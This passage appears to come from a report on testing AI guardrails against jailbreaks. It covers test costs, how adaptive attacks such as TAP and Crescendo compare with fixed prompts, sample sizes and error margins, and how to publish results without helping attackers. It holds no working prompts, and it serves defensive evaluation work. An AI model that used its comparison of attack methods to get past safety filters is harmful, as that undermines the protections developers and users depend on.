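The fixed prompts in this example require 200 messages. The full test requires up to 35,800 with the guardrail on, and TAP, Crescendo and random rewording account for 95% of them. The attacking models, the judge and the people who check the answers add further costs. Each new version of the guardrail needs a new search.

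A developer who updates a filter every week can't do all this each time. A reasonable compromise is to run the fixed and saved attacks on every update, to catch obvious breakage, and to repeat the adaptive searches before major releases. The published report should then give the date of the last adaptive search, since a buyer might otherwise assume the search covered the current version.

Splitting a test by attack method also leaves fewer items for each figure. One of CourtGuard's datasets has 210 items from ten attack methods, or about 21 per method if divided evenly. At a recall of 80%, the margin of error on 21 attacks is about 17 percentage points. Establishing a low success rate takes even more items. A tester needs 299 goals with no successes to show with 95% confidence that a method succeeds on fewer than 1% of goals.

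A report should give the separate counts behind the total, even when they are small. Counts such as "17 of 21" take little space, and readers can work out the uncertainty from them. A tester with little money would do better to test three very different methods on 200 goals each than 30 methods on 20 each.

The most serious objection is that attackers can learn from the report which attacks work. Someone who reads the example above learns to skip the fixed prompts and use Crescendo, and the Mousetrap results showed that such information is useful. Experts can run published attacks themselves, so the report would mainly help people who don't know where to start.

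The tester can reduce this risk without hiding the result. A public report could list "adaptive multi-turn attack, 35%" and leave out the method's name until the developer has fixed the weakness. Buyers and auditors would get the full version in confidence. The public report never needs to include working prompts.

Ulurmak and Kurban point out that private test sets leak less but are harder for outsiders to audit. Oblakov and colleagues released their filter but kept the training data, test sets and test code internal, so nobody else can check the Russian results exactly. CAISI, by contrast, published its improvements to the testing software. Guardrail testers can usually publish their software and scoring rules safely, and another tester needs both to repeat the measurement with new prompts.
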